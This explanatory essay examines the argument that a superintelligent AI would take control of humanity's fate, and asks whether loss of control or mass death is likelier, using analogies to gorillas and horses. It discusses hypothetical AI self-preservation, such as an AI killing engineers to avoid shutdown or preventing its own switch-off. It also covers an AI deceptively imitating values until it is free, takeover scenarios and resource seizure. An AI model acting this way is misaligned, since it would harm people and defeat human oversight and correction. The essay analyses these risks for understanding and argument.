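# The Power-Imbalance Argument about AI Risk: Losing Control Versus Being Killed

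## What the argument says and the terms it needs

The power-imbalance argument is about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking and planning. Some people who fear such a system expect it to kill every human. Others think the main danger is the loss of control that would come before any killing. They reason that once a superintelligence exists and has no concern for people, it will decide what happens to them, and they will have no say in whether it kills them or leaves them alone.

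### The premises

In steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. AI systems become far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking and planning.
2. Where one party is far more capable than another, the more capable party decides what happens to both.
3. The AI is indifferent to people: it gives their survival no weight of its own, for or against.
4. So what becomes of people depends on the AI's decisions, whether or not those decisions kill anyone.

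The gap in ability, together with the claim about who decides, is enough to make people dependent on a superintelligence, and equally so whether it is kind or indifferent. But an indifferent one would not have people's welfare among its own goals when it made decisions. This doesn't guarantee harm. A farmer with no affection for bees may still protect them for the sake of the orchard, and the philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, allows that an AI unconcerned with human flourishing might care about people in this instrumental way. Such care would last as long as people were useful.

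The step from ability to decision is the one most open to attack, because a very intelligent system with no access to the outside world would decide very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, lists three conditions for a loss of control: AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy them somewhere that gives them the opportunity. The last condition depends on whether the system works on things like power grids, what channels it has to the outside world, and which actions its operators authorise. The premises above don't mention this kind of access. Defenders usually answer that a superintelligence would obtain whatever access it lacked. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023) grants the prospect of superintelligence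 for the sake of discussion, but calls it "an article of faith" in this literature that such a system could defeat human attempts to limit its power.

The claim that AI would be indifferent to humans also needs support, since developers do not set out to build indifferent machines. The usual support is misalignment, meaning that an AI's goals differ from what its developers intended. Bales reports the case that nobody yet has a reliable technical method for giving AI systems desirable goals, so nobody can assume that a powerful system will respect human flourishing. He also lists ways this could turn out wrong, such as developers controlling the goals imperfectly but well enough to secure some minimal respect for humans. An AI with a faint or distorted concern for people would be misaligned but not indifferent, so the argument as stated does not cover it.

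The argument does not require an AI that feels anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the relevant capabilities, including deception, purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. Words such as "want" and "decide" in the argument can be read the same way.

### Turing, Minsky and Yudkowsky

The idea that machines might take charge is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) reasoned that intelligent machines would not die and could improve one another by talking. He concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", though the passage describes no deaths. He referred listeners to Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*, which had raised the same possibility. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on Turing's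 remarks, places the line in a discussion of whether it would be sensible to build such machines at all, in which Turing was thinking mainly of intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, emphasized dependence. Brad Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a magazine article about an early robot, quoted him as saying that people might never recover control once computers had it. "We would survive at their sufferance", Minsky said, and with luck as pets. Sparrow later used this remark to argue against even a friendly superintelligence. Darrach also reported that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, a prediction that proved too early.

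Darrach himself made an early version of the point about motive. He wrote that programmers could make a computer test its important decisions for their value to human beings, but that a computer able to write its own programs could write one that overrode the test. "There need be no question of computer malice", he added. He thought that if a computer in charge of the economy or nuclear defences came to rank efficiency above ethics, it could destroy the social order or humanity, but he did not say which was more likely.

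The best-known statement comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s. In a 2008 essay he described an AI that neither hates nor loves the reader but is still a threat, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published, Yudkowsky applied the same idea to an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such an AI has no goal of harming people, but every person it leaves alive is material it has not turned into paperclips. In Minsky's version humans survive for as long as the computers allow it, whereas in Yudkowsky's the AI kills them.

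### Three claims about motive, likelihood and value

Minsky and Yudkowsky agree about where the power would lie but disagree about what would follow. People who use the argument often conflate three claims that need separate defences. The motive claim is that an AI can harm people, or take control from them, without malice. The likelihood claim is that loss of control is more likely than mass death. The value claim is that loss of control is bad even if everyone survives.

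A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the others. Someone who holds only the motive claim might accept that no malice is needed, but expect a superintelligence to kill everybody and think that life under a gentle machine would have been acceptable. Someone who holds only the likelihood claim might believe that machines will seize power only if somebody builds hostility into them, expect this to happen, expect the victor to keep most people alive as subjects, and think a comfortable life as a subject would be no loss. This second set of beliefs is odd but consistent.

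The value claim is just as independent. Sparrow argues that humans would be unfree even under a friendly superintelligence, and his argument doesn't depend on how often such a system would kill. Someone could agree with him and still think that only a hostile machine would ever take over, and that it would kill everyone.

The likelihood claim needs some care, because one reading of it is true by arithmetic. Write L for the event that people lose control to AI, and D for mass death. Any world in which AI takes control and then kills people en masse is also a world in which AI has taken control, so

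P(L) ≥ P(L and D)

whatever anyone believes about AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of losing control is 20 per cent and that the chance of mass death, if control is gone, is 70 per cent. Then loss of control has a probability of 0.20, and loss of control with mass death has a probability of 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. Loss of control comes out likelier, and yet mass death is what usually goes with it. A sceptic about extinction who wins the argument on these terms has won very little. The claim worth disputing is that P(D | L) is below one half: given that people have lost control, mass death is less likely than not. Deaths from AI that people still control, such as an attack with a weapon that someone designed with its help, fall outside the comparison.

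### Killing as an aim, as a means and as a side effect

A person who doubts that AI would "deliberately harm people" may be denying any of three things: that it would kill people as an aim, as a means, or as a side effect. An AI kills as an aim when people's deaths are its goal, as they might be if a government programmed it to exterminate an enemy population. It kills as a means when killing helps it reach some other goal. For example, an AI that runs a factory might kill the engineers who are on their way to switch it off, because it couldn't fill orders once it was off. It kills as a side effect when people die from something it does for other reasons. For example, it might cover farmland with power stations, and the people who lived off the land would starve.

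An AI without malice does not hate people, so it lacks the most familiar reason for wanting them dead, but the engineers are still in danger. The AI in the factory kills them deliberately in the plainest sense, because it chose and planned their deaths, though it would have ignored them had they stayed at home. The starvation case is harder to classify. An indifferent AI may foresee the deaths and go ahead because they do not count against its plan. Whether that is "deliberate" is largely a question about the word, so two people who expect exactly the same events can disagree over whether AI would deliberately kill anyone.

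Sparrow's summary of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes an AI that comes to see people as a threat or a nuisance, and the paperclip machine that uses them as raw material. Taken literally, the paperclip machine and the line about atoms describe killing as a means, since taking people apart serves the AI's goal, although the deaths as such contribute nothing. Writers often treat both as illustrations of side effects. An AI's reason for killing people matters for prediction, because if people posed no threat, it would lose one reason to kill them, but their farmland and atoms would be as useful to it as before.

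### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against people's will, and people cannot take it back. Disempowerment is a broader term for people losing the ability to shape what happens to them, whether or not they die. Bales mentions that this could happen without a takeover if a group of humans used AI to seize power over everyone else, or if AI made the world too complex for people to understand or steer. Extinction means that every human is dead, so a disaster that killed nine people in ten would be mass death but not extinction.

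"Power" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Power-to is the ability to get things done. In Bales's example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains wealth and the patients regain their health, so both can do more and nobody has to lose power. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach has power over the players, deciding how they train and who plays where. Following the philosopher Amy Allen, Bales notes that this does not disempower the players, because they consent and the coach uses the power for their good. He therefore looks for the further conditions under which AI systems' gaining power would lead to people losing it, rather than assuming that one follows from the other.

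Bales separates three forms that human disempowerment could take. One is domination, which is illegitimate power-over. Having the power is enough, so a tenant whose landlord can evict her on a whim is dominated even if the landlord never does it. Bales spends most of his paper on AI systems that actively use such power, because he thinks it fairly clear that AI systems would at least hold it once they were capable enough and controlled enough of the economy and the military.

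Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter, company and something worth doing. People can be incapacitated without being ordered to do anything. For example, if a dam upstream dries up a village's river, the villagers can no longer farm.

Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the course of civilisation. A resident who runs her own household as she likes but has no vote on town decisions is in a similar position on a small scale. A human dictator of the whole world would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human would still control civilisation's course. Disenfranchisement need not make daily life worse. Bales describes people who keep most of Earth's resources and flourish there while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy.

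Bales treats extinction separately, but he sees links in both directions. Disenfranchisement could make extinction more likely, because the people who now make many of the decisions care whether humanity continues, and the systems that replaced them would not. Extinction would almost certainly end human influence, unless people left behind a plan for AI systems to carry out. The definitions don't settle whether disempowerment is bad, and Bales mostly leaves that question open. He observes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society is a different matter from the loss of democratic control.

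### How official documents define loss of control

Official documents mostly use the phrase "loss of control". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an engineering analysis. The 2026 definition also includes cases where a path exists but would be extremely costly.

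Neither version mentions deaths or malice. The 2026 edition discusses severity separately, reporting that some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" and that others find such scenarios implausible. It thus treats marginalisation and extinction as possible outcomes of the same kind of event, much as the power-imbalance argument does.

Definitions of loss of control differ in scope. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the engineering analysis also quotes, describes it as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that would include one company's temporary trouble controlling one model. The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is narrower. It covers active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and a footnote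 excludes the passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August 2026, includes both kinds in one definition.

All of these concern control over AI systems. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that people ultimately care about other things, such as a reliable supply of food. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that writers often imply that losing control of an AI leads to losing control in this broader sense, without explaining how. An AI could escape its developers and leave the food supply untouched. It could also disrupt people's lives badly enough to deprive them of control without gaining any itself. The power-imbalance argument is about people's control over their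 own lives, so evidence that an AI has escaped its developers supports the argument only when combined with an account of how everyone else comes to depend on what the AI does.

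## Gorillas and humans: what a gap in ability does to the weaker side

Gorillas live alongside a far more capable species. People decide how much forest gorillas keep, who may hunt in it, and whether a vet treats one that has a snare wound. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used gorillas to describe where people might end up. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page by the research group AI Impacts, quotes his definition of the "gorilla problem" as the question of whether humans can maintain "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are. The definition doesn't include survival, and a gorilla in a well-guarded park may live to old age with no supremacy and little autonomy.

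### The second species argument

In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay on general-purpose AI, Russell argues that intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species. Because people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, he reasons, they face the problem of keeping power, for ever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. He was blunter in a magazine article about sceptics, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), writing that chimpanzees and other species "survive only because we deign to allow it".

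Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called this the "second species" argument, since people might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does well across a broad range of cognitive tasks.) He defended a version with four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
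3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals and will compete with them.
4. Once such AIs exist, they will end up in control of what happens to humanity.

Ngo claimed only that there was a significant chance of all this happening if nobody made a concerted effort to prevent it. Ngo judged each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, and was most confident about intelligence, then control, then misalignment, and least confident that AIs would pursue large-scale goals.

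AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a shorter version of the argument: humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities, another "species" with abilities superior to ours would come to dominate us in the same way, and AI will in effect be such a species, so it will dominate humans. This version has no premise about the AI systems' goals. (AI Impacts separately lists the argument that people will lose control by leaving most decisions to more competent systems.) The group's wiki page has a stronger conclusion, that the future would lose most of its value. That makes it an argument about existential risk, or "x-risk", the risk of an event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. A comparison with gorillas can't establish this stronger conclusion by itself, because who is in charge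 and how good the future is are separate questions.

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduces the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion that this is scary. He calls the logic very far from airtight but likes the argument as a way to prompt intuitions. Those intuitions come from what people have done to other animals, and what they have done to gorillas is well documented.

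### What people have done to gorillas

About 99 per cent of all gorillas are western lowland gorillas. In *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees*, Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues (2018) combined surveys from 59 sites in five countries between 2003 and 2013. They estimated that there were 361,900 of these gorillas and that the number was falling by 2.7 per cent a year. Five years at that rate would leave about 316,000, the figure for 2018 that Inverse attributed to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species. At the same rate, the population would halve roughly every 25 years.

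Grauer's gorilla, a subspecies from the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, has declined by roughly 60 per cent in about 20 years, and fewer than 7,000 remain, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). Mountain gorillas are rarer, but their numbers have risen from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000. The usual total of 1,063 combines a count of 604 in the Virunga volcanoes in 2015–2016 with a count of at least 459 in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest in 2018, according to UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise*. A Ugandan official said that preliminary data from a newer census show further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

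Some of the apparent growth at Bwindi may come from better counting. The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* reports that each systematic sweep of the forest missed more than half the groups and solitary animals. The trend in the Virungas is more certain, because researchers have monitored gorillas there daily since the late 1960s.

Strindberg and colleagues found that the greatest threats to western lowland gorillas were poaching, disease and habitat degradation. Hunters once reached these forests only on foot or by canoe, but new roads have made access easier, according to Live Science's *Half of Western Lowland Gorillas May Vanish by 2040*. *Gorilla gorilla (amended version of 2016 assessment)* (Maisels, Strindberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that Gabon lost half its gorillas between 1983 and 2000.

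The most detailed record of how people kill gorillas comes from the Virungas. In *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*, Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011) used data from 1967 to 2008 on gorillas accustomed to human observers. People killed 26 of these gorillas. Three died as a side effect of hunting, in snares set for other animals. Villagers or poachers killed eight as a means to other ends, which included capturing gorillas for the pet trade, stopping crop raids, and getting meat. Militia groups shot the other fifteen, in a region where armed forces had occupied land in and around the parks since the 1990s. Robbins and colleagues do not list hatred of gorillas among the motives.

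Human choices only partly explain gorilla deaths from disease. Some scientists estimate that Ebola has killed about a third of the world's wild gorillas, according to WWF's *Western lowland gorilla*. *Population dynamics of western gorillas at Mbeli Bai* (2022) reports that numbers at one clearing in the Republic of Congo grew by 3.5 per cent a year for ten years after an outbreak but were still 85 per cent below their earlier level. Nobody chose those deaths, but gorillas also catch infections from people who come close to them, which the Ugandan official named as one of the biggest threats to mountain gorillas.

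The recovery in the Virungas was much more deliberate. Rangers patrol the whole area, but habituated groups also have their own daytime guards and vets who treat life-threatening illness and injury. Robbins and colleagues compared habituated and unhabituated groups, adjusting for animals that moved between them. Habituated gorillas increased by 4.1 per cent a year, fast enough to double in about 17 years, while the others declined by 0.7 per cent a year. Because this was not a randomised experiment, the researchers looked for other explanations. They found no significant sign that food supply or group size limited breeding, and in 1,000 simulations of the habituated population, chance changed the growth rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. They estimated that vets could account for up to 40 per cent of the difference in growth and credited most of the rest to protection from poachers.

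This took more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average. They removed more than 1,500 snares a year. Some of the money came from tourism, which brought Rwanda's park service about $8 million in 2008. In Uganda, people living near the gorillas receive a share of tourism revenue, and the official told Xinhua that this makes them less likely to see the animals as a threat.

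The gorilla case supports the motive claim well. People took control of gorillas' prospects and killed a great many of them, mostly while pursuing other goals. The case gives much less support to the likelihood claim, that loss of control is more likely than mass death. Mountain gorillas are the obvious example of animals that survive without control over their future, but they make up only about one gorilla in 300. Gorilla populations have usually declined steeply. WWF estimates that the number of western lowland gorillas fell by more than 60 per cent over 20 to 25 years.

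Even that comparison may be too optimistic if an AI is indifferent to people. Mountain gorillas recovered because some people wanted them to live and others could earn money from them. An AI that gave human survival no weight would be more like the people who set snares for antelope than like the vets. It might still protect people while they were useful to it, as tourism makes gorillas useful. The gorillas' recovery is also insecure. Senckenberg warns that the gains could quickly reverse without continued protection, and ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026) reports that the forest at Bwindi is not growing along with the population.

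### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Intelligence does not bring dominance in most of the animal kingdom. AI Impacts gives the example of elephants, which are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Ngo's version of the argument can accommodate this example because it concerns the abilities people use to control the world, namely coordinating complex societies and deploying advanced technology, and elephants have neither. Similarly, a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but controls nothing, because skill at arithmetic does not give it those abilities. Russell notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but that this does little to help them.

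But if only these abilities matter, the link between ability and dominance rests mainly on one species and is no longer a general law of nature. Ngo also thinks that human success depended on a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. A prediction about AI therefore needs some account of what would drive the AI, and the shorter version of the argument from AI Impacts omits this.

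Another objection is that humans owe their power to accumulated knowledge and to systems that let them coordinate, such as banks and instant messaging. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average 21st-century American who can order drinks from across the oceans. If Bob's advantage comes from his society, an AI somewhat cleverer than any one person would still be weaker than a society. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

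Grace doubts that this protects people in the long run. AI systems would probably be better than humans at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another, so their advantage might be even larger than a comparison of individual minds suggests. She thinks the point matters more for how quickly AI systems could gain power and whether they would have access to society's resources. People draw on society's knowledge and wealth through jobs, property and legal rights, and they could deny these to AI systems or keep the systems' earnings. That would slow a gradual rise to power, but it would do less to stop systems that could take what they needed without permission.

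Grace also questions whether intelligence matters more than money, allies and social standing. She uses an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". One answer is that humans are too alike for such comparisons to be very informative. Grace replies that chess machines reached amateur level in the 1950s but world-champion level only in 1997, which suggests that human skill varies widely. Still, a grandmaster and a beginner share language, tools and institutions, which gorillas lack.

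Corporations raise a related difficulty, because they can do far more than any individual, pursue goals that differ from most people's, and seek power, yet people mostly keep them in check. Grace considers the reply that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in. She accepts that this may be a real difference, but says that the argument about AI should then state it as a premise. That premise seems reasonable, at least for AI systems that can work without human staff.

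Relations between countries are perhaps a better model than relations between species. AI Impacts points out that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones but do not wipe them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. This has some force as an argument against extinction, but it is a weak argument against loss of control, since colonised countries did lose control to their rulers. Their later independence is more hopeful, but colonised people could learn any skill or technology their rulers had, and the rulers often relied on their labour. Gorillas have never been able to close the gap with humans in that way. For the comparison to be reassuring about control, we would need to know whether people could close the gap with a superintelligence, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

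The clearest difference is that people design AI, whereas gorillas had no part in designing people. Russell replies that the danger comes from how people design it. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds ways to achieve it. Nobody can specify human preferences completely, so a very capable machine would pursue an objective that leaves out things people care about. It could do so without being conscious or forming its own goals. Russell also argues that people couldn't turn off a superintelligent machine, because it would foresee the attempt and prevent it in order to achieve its objective.

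But the difference still matters, and Russell's own work depends on it. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them, an option gorillas never had. Ngo's argument likewise covers only what happens without a concerted effort at prevention. Grace is more optimistic about ordinary training. She notes that systems trained on pictures of faces hardly ever leave out the nose, and suggests that systems trained on human values might come similarly close. But she adds that a system might understand its situation and imitate the desired values until it was free to act on others. The gorilla comparison is therefore best read as a description of where people would stand if their attempts at design failed, and it provides no evidence about how likely that failure is.

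### Why AI could gain power without people losing it

Bales asks whether people would lose power if AI systems acquired a great deal of it. One quick argument is that they would, because one party can gain power only if another loses it. Bales accepts this for domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but it is false of power-to, as his example of the cancer cure showed.

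The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power-to. Money, technology and energy help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would have reason to acquire them. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. The quick argument starts from power-to and ends with people under someone's control. Bales concludes that the argument is invalid because it uses "power" in two senses.

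In *If We Succeed*, Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, which falls somewhere between the two senses. People could not stop a machine with this kind of power from achieving its objectives, so how much they lost would depend on how much those objectives covered. A machine whose only objective was to win chess games could be unstoppable at chess and leave everything else to people.

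Bales looks for better arguments in the reasons AI systems might have to control people. Human labour could help a system achieve its goals, and uncontrolled people might shut the system down or build a rival. Both reasons apply most strongly in a middle range of ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, because a less capable system could not control people, while a more capable one could do the work better itself and people would pose little threat to it.

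If AI improves fairly continuously, it should pass through a middle range in which it can overpower people but still needs or fears them. But there may be no such range, because any system able to overpower people might already be too capable to need or fear them. Bales also mentions that a system with uneven abilities could be good enough at seizing power but still depend on humans for some work. Or a system might rule people only until it outgrew them, and then leave them alone. Even then, Bales notes, a far more capable system might change the world in dangerous ways, and would have one less reason to avoid harming people if they had nothing to offer it.

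Even in the middle range, force may not be the best way for an AI system to get what people have. War harms the winner too, and countries often get the products of one another's labour by trading. If an AI system attacked people, they would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several powerful systems existed, people might ally with some of them against others. Instead of attacking, a system could pay people to work for it. To protect itself, it might only need to keep people from getting a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do.

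The argument that trade would keep the peace has weaknesses, however. Bales cites research by Martin and colleagues which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country depends less on any one of the others. He suggests that trade might therefore do most for peace in a world with a single advanced AI. But in that world people would have no other powerful AI to ally with, so trade and alliances work best under opposite conditions. Trade also requires people to have something to sell, so it offers little protection once a system has risen above the middle range. And it can be a means of control, as critics say of China's Belt and Road lending and of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

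People could also lose out without anyone trying to control them. A system that gathers land, minerals or energy may take what others need, and what it builds may make the world harder to live in. This argument does not depend on the middle range, because it works even if people are neither useful nor threatening. It also fits the case of gorillas better, because people have wanted the forest and the antelope but have seldom wanted gorillas to obey them.

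How much people would lose this way depends on what Bales calls the scope of an AI system's goals. A stock-trading system might have the narrow goal of advising on one trade within the next minute, or the broad goal of making as much money as possible, by any means and without end. A system with narrow goals needs few resources, whereas one with broad goals can always use more. Bales regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals of the broad kind. The extra premises differ for each form of disempowerment:

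| Form of disempowerment | What must be true besides AI systems gaining power-to | Does it depend on the middle range? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination, as a power never used | AI systems control enough of the economy and the military to compel people, and nothing makes them answer to people's interests | No |
| Domination in active use | AI systems have a reason to control people, and force serves them better than trade | Yes |
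| Incapacitation | Some systems have broad goals, and pursue them by controlling people or by taking resources people need for a decent life | Only if it comes about through control of people |
| Disenfranchisement | Some systems have broad goals, and gain control of most of the people or resources that shape civilisation | Only if it comes about through control of people |

The argument is strongest for domination as an unused power. This follows fairly directly once AI systems are capable enough and run the important institutions, although Bales allows that AI systems might set up institutions that restrain one another. The argument for active domination needs the most demanding premises, unless one accepts the view Bales favours, that controlling people for one's own purposes dominates them even if they happen to benefit. On that view, an AI could dominate people without force, by hiring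 them and thereby gaining control over them.

Disenfranchisement can also be partial. In Bales's example, people keep most of Earth while AI systems hold the rest of the galaxy. He gives two ways this could happen. The systems might have some minimal concern for people, though they would then no longer be indifferent. Or people might have weapons so destructive, and so likely to survive a first attack, that taking Earth wouldn't be worth the risk.

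Bales considers the existing arguments that AI will have broad goals and overwhelming ability speculative. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about both, he thinks the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong. Otherwise, he thinks the case for its radical forms is notably weaker. But broad goals may matter less than this suggests, since he concedes in a footnote that many systems with modest needs could together strip people of resources, as locusts strip a field. The gorillas' history seems closer to this than to harm by a single agent with unlimited wants. A poacher who sets a snare wants one antelope, but many people with similarly limited wants have helped to reduce gorilla numbers by half or more.

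## Would a fully indifferent AI kill people?

Gorillas still exist partly because some people wanted them to live, and partly because nobody had both the means and a reason to use all of their forest. A fully indifferent superintelligence would not care whether people lived, and it might have both the means and a reason to use all the land they need to survive.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) considers only an AI that is truly indifferent to people and all other sentient life. He assumes that more resources would help the AI achieve its goals and that people could not stop it. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. He and Yudkowsky made the case at greater length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds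 It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that the AI will most likely wipe people out as it uses up the Earth in pursuit of some goal, though they don't mean the book's title to express complete certainty.

A simple inequality shows why full indifference makes such a difference. Let B be what the AI would gain by using something that people need to live, and C what it would cost to do so. Let U be what living people are worth to the AI as workers or trading partners, and K any weight it gives to their survival for its own sake. The AI goes ahead if

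B > C + U + K

Full indifference means that K = 0. People then survive only if the AI would gain less from killing them than the effort of doing so plus their usefulness to it. Even a tiny gain is enough if it exceeds that total.

### Four ways people could die

Soares starts with the biosphere, which an AI could burn for fuel. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of it yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 parts in ten billion. If both figures are right, the Sun takes less than a thousandth of a second to give off as much energy as burning the whole biosphere would yield.

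Soares thinks even this would be worth collecting, because it would save time. As the universe expands, distant galaxies keep passing out of reach, so an AI that wanted as many as possible would lose some with every delay. If it burned crops and forests, people would starve as a side effect. Using human bodies as well would be killing as a means, but it would add very little because bodies are such a small part of the biosphere.

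The Sun offers far more energy. An AI could enclose it in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures nearly all its light, or take it apart for material. Either would freeze the Earth and kill people as a side effect. Yudkowsky calculates that an AI leaving a gap in the shell to light the Earth would give up 4.5 ten-billionths of the energy it collects. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and notes that Arnault would refuse. The comparison is a little unfair, since millions of people could ask Arnault for $77 and there is only one Earth. But if K is zero, the AI gains nothing it values by giving up even that much energy.

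Industry on Earth could make the planet uninhabitable long before anyone finished a Dyson sphere. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introductory essay written independently of the book, describes machinery that copies itself until its heat and waste make Earth unlivable, perhaps within a few months. According to a review on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, the book tells a similar story, in which a fictional AI named Sable builds fusion plants until Earth is too hot for people but still cool enough for factories, and the oceans boil away as coolant. These deaths are also a side effect. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

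Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. By a rough calculation, warming the surface by 30°C would take about half as much heat again as the Sun supplies, or 3,000 times present energy use, because the heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Reaching that level would take between eleven and twelve doublings. To do so in four months, this industry would have to double about every ten days, far faster than anything people have managed. If it doubled once a year, the same warming would take about twelve years. Slower growth would give people more warning, but an AI that kept expanding would eventually reach the same temperature.

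The fourth danger is that people could build a rival. Soares points out that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks that killing people would be easier than making everything the AI builds safe against whatever they came up with next. The AI would be killing people as a means of preventing a rival, but this is the least certain of the four dangers because it could also prevent one by destroying the chip factories and watching for new ones. Soares answers that monitoring would have to work against people who were trying to evade it. A reader replied under the post that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what people use to stay alive. Killing everyone would also take resources, and Soares gives no figures for either option.

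A rival is a serious threat to an AI mainly in Bales's middle range, where the AI can overpower people but still needs or fears them. Only an AI far more powerful than that could dismantle the Sun, and MIRI's point about heat and waste is specifically about an AI too powerful to see people as a threat. So by the time an AI no longer had the motive to kill people deliberately, it would be more capable of killing them by accident.

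### Asteroids, cows and horses

A common objection is that space is full of energy and material, so an AI could mine the asteroids and leave Earth alone. Soares replies that it could mine both. Because it wouldn't have to choose, it would have reason to mine Earth as long as the resources here were worth more than the effort of collecting them. An AI would also start out on Earth and have its first factories here.

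Other objections are based on animals that people keep and have not wiped out, such as cows. Soares answers that people cannot yet turn the matter in a cow into anything more useful to them than a cow, and that cattle numbers may collapse once laboratories can grow meat. The example also offers little reassurance, because most cows are slaughtered.

Horses are the more interesting case, because people did replace them. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that horse numbers fell by more than 80 per cent from a peak around 1910. American figures support this, with a slightly later peak. In *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, Kilby (2007) gives counts of horses and mules at five-year intervals, which peak at 26.5 million in 1915 and fall 88 per cent to 3.1 million in 1960. The later counts may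 be too low, because official surveys began to miss horses that people kept for recreation.

The evidence for the "massive upsurge in death" that the supplement also mentions is more mixed. In the early 1920s, numbers fell largely because farmers raised fewer foals, but slaughter became more important later. In Csorba's (1959) report for the US Department of Agriculture, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, the number of animals slaughtered for pet food and other animal feed was 6 per cent of the number that disappeared from farms in 1940, and averaged about 40 per cent from 1948 to 1958. Csorba's yearly figures add up to about 3.4 million slaughtered between 1940 and 1958, while the number on farms fell by about 11 million.

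Farmers decided how many foals were born, so they could reduce the number of horses without killing any. People would keep having children even if an AI no longer needed people, unless it controlled their breeding or took away what they lived on. The historian Matthew Lowenstein's explanation for the fall in horse numbers fits the second possibility. In an interview about his paper, *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, he says that people were fond of horses, but not fond enough to set aside huge amounts of land forever to grow their feed. An indifferent AI with other uses for farmland would have the same incentive to stop growing food on it, and no fondness for people to discourage it.

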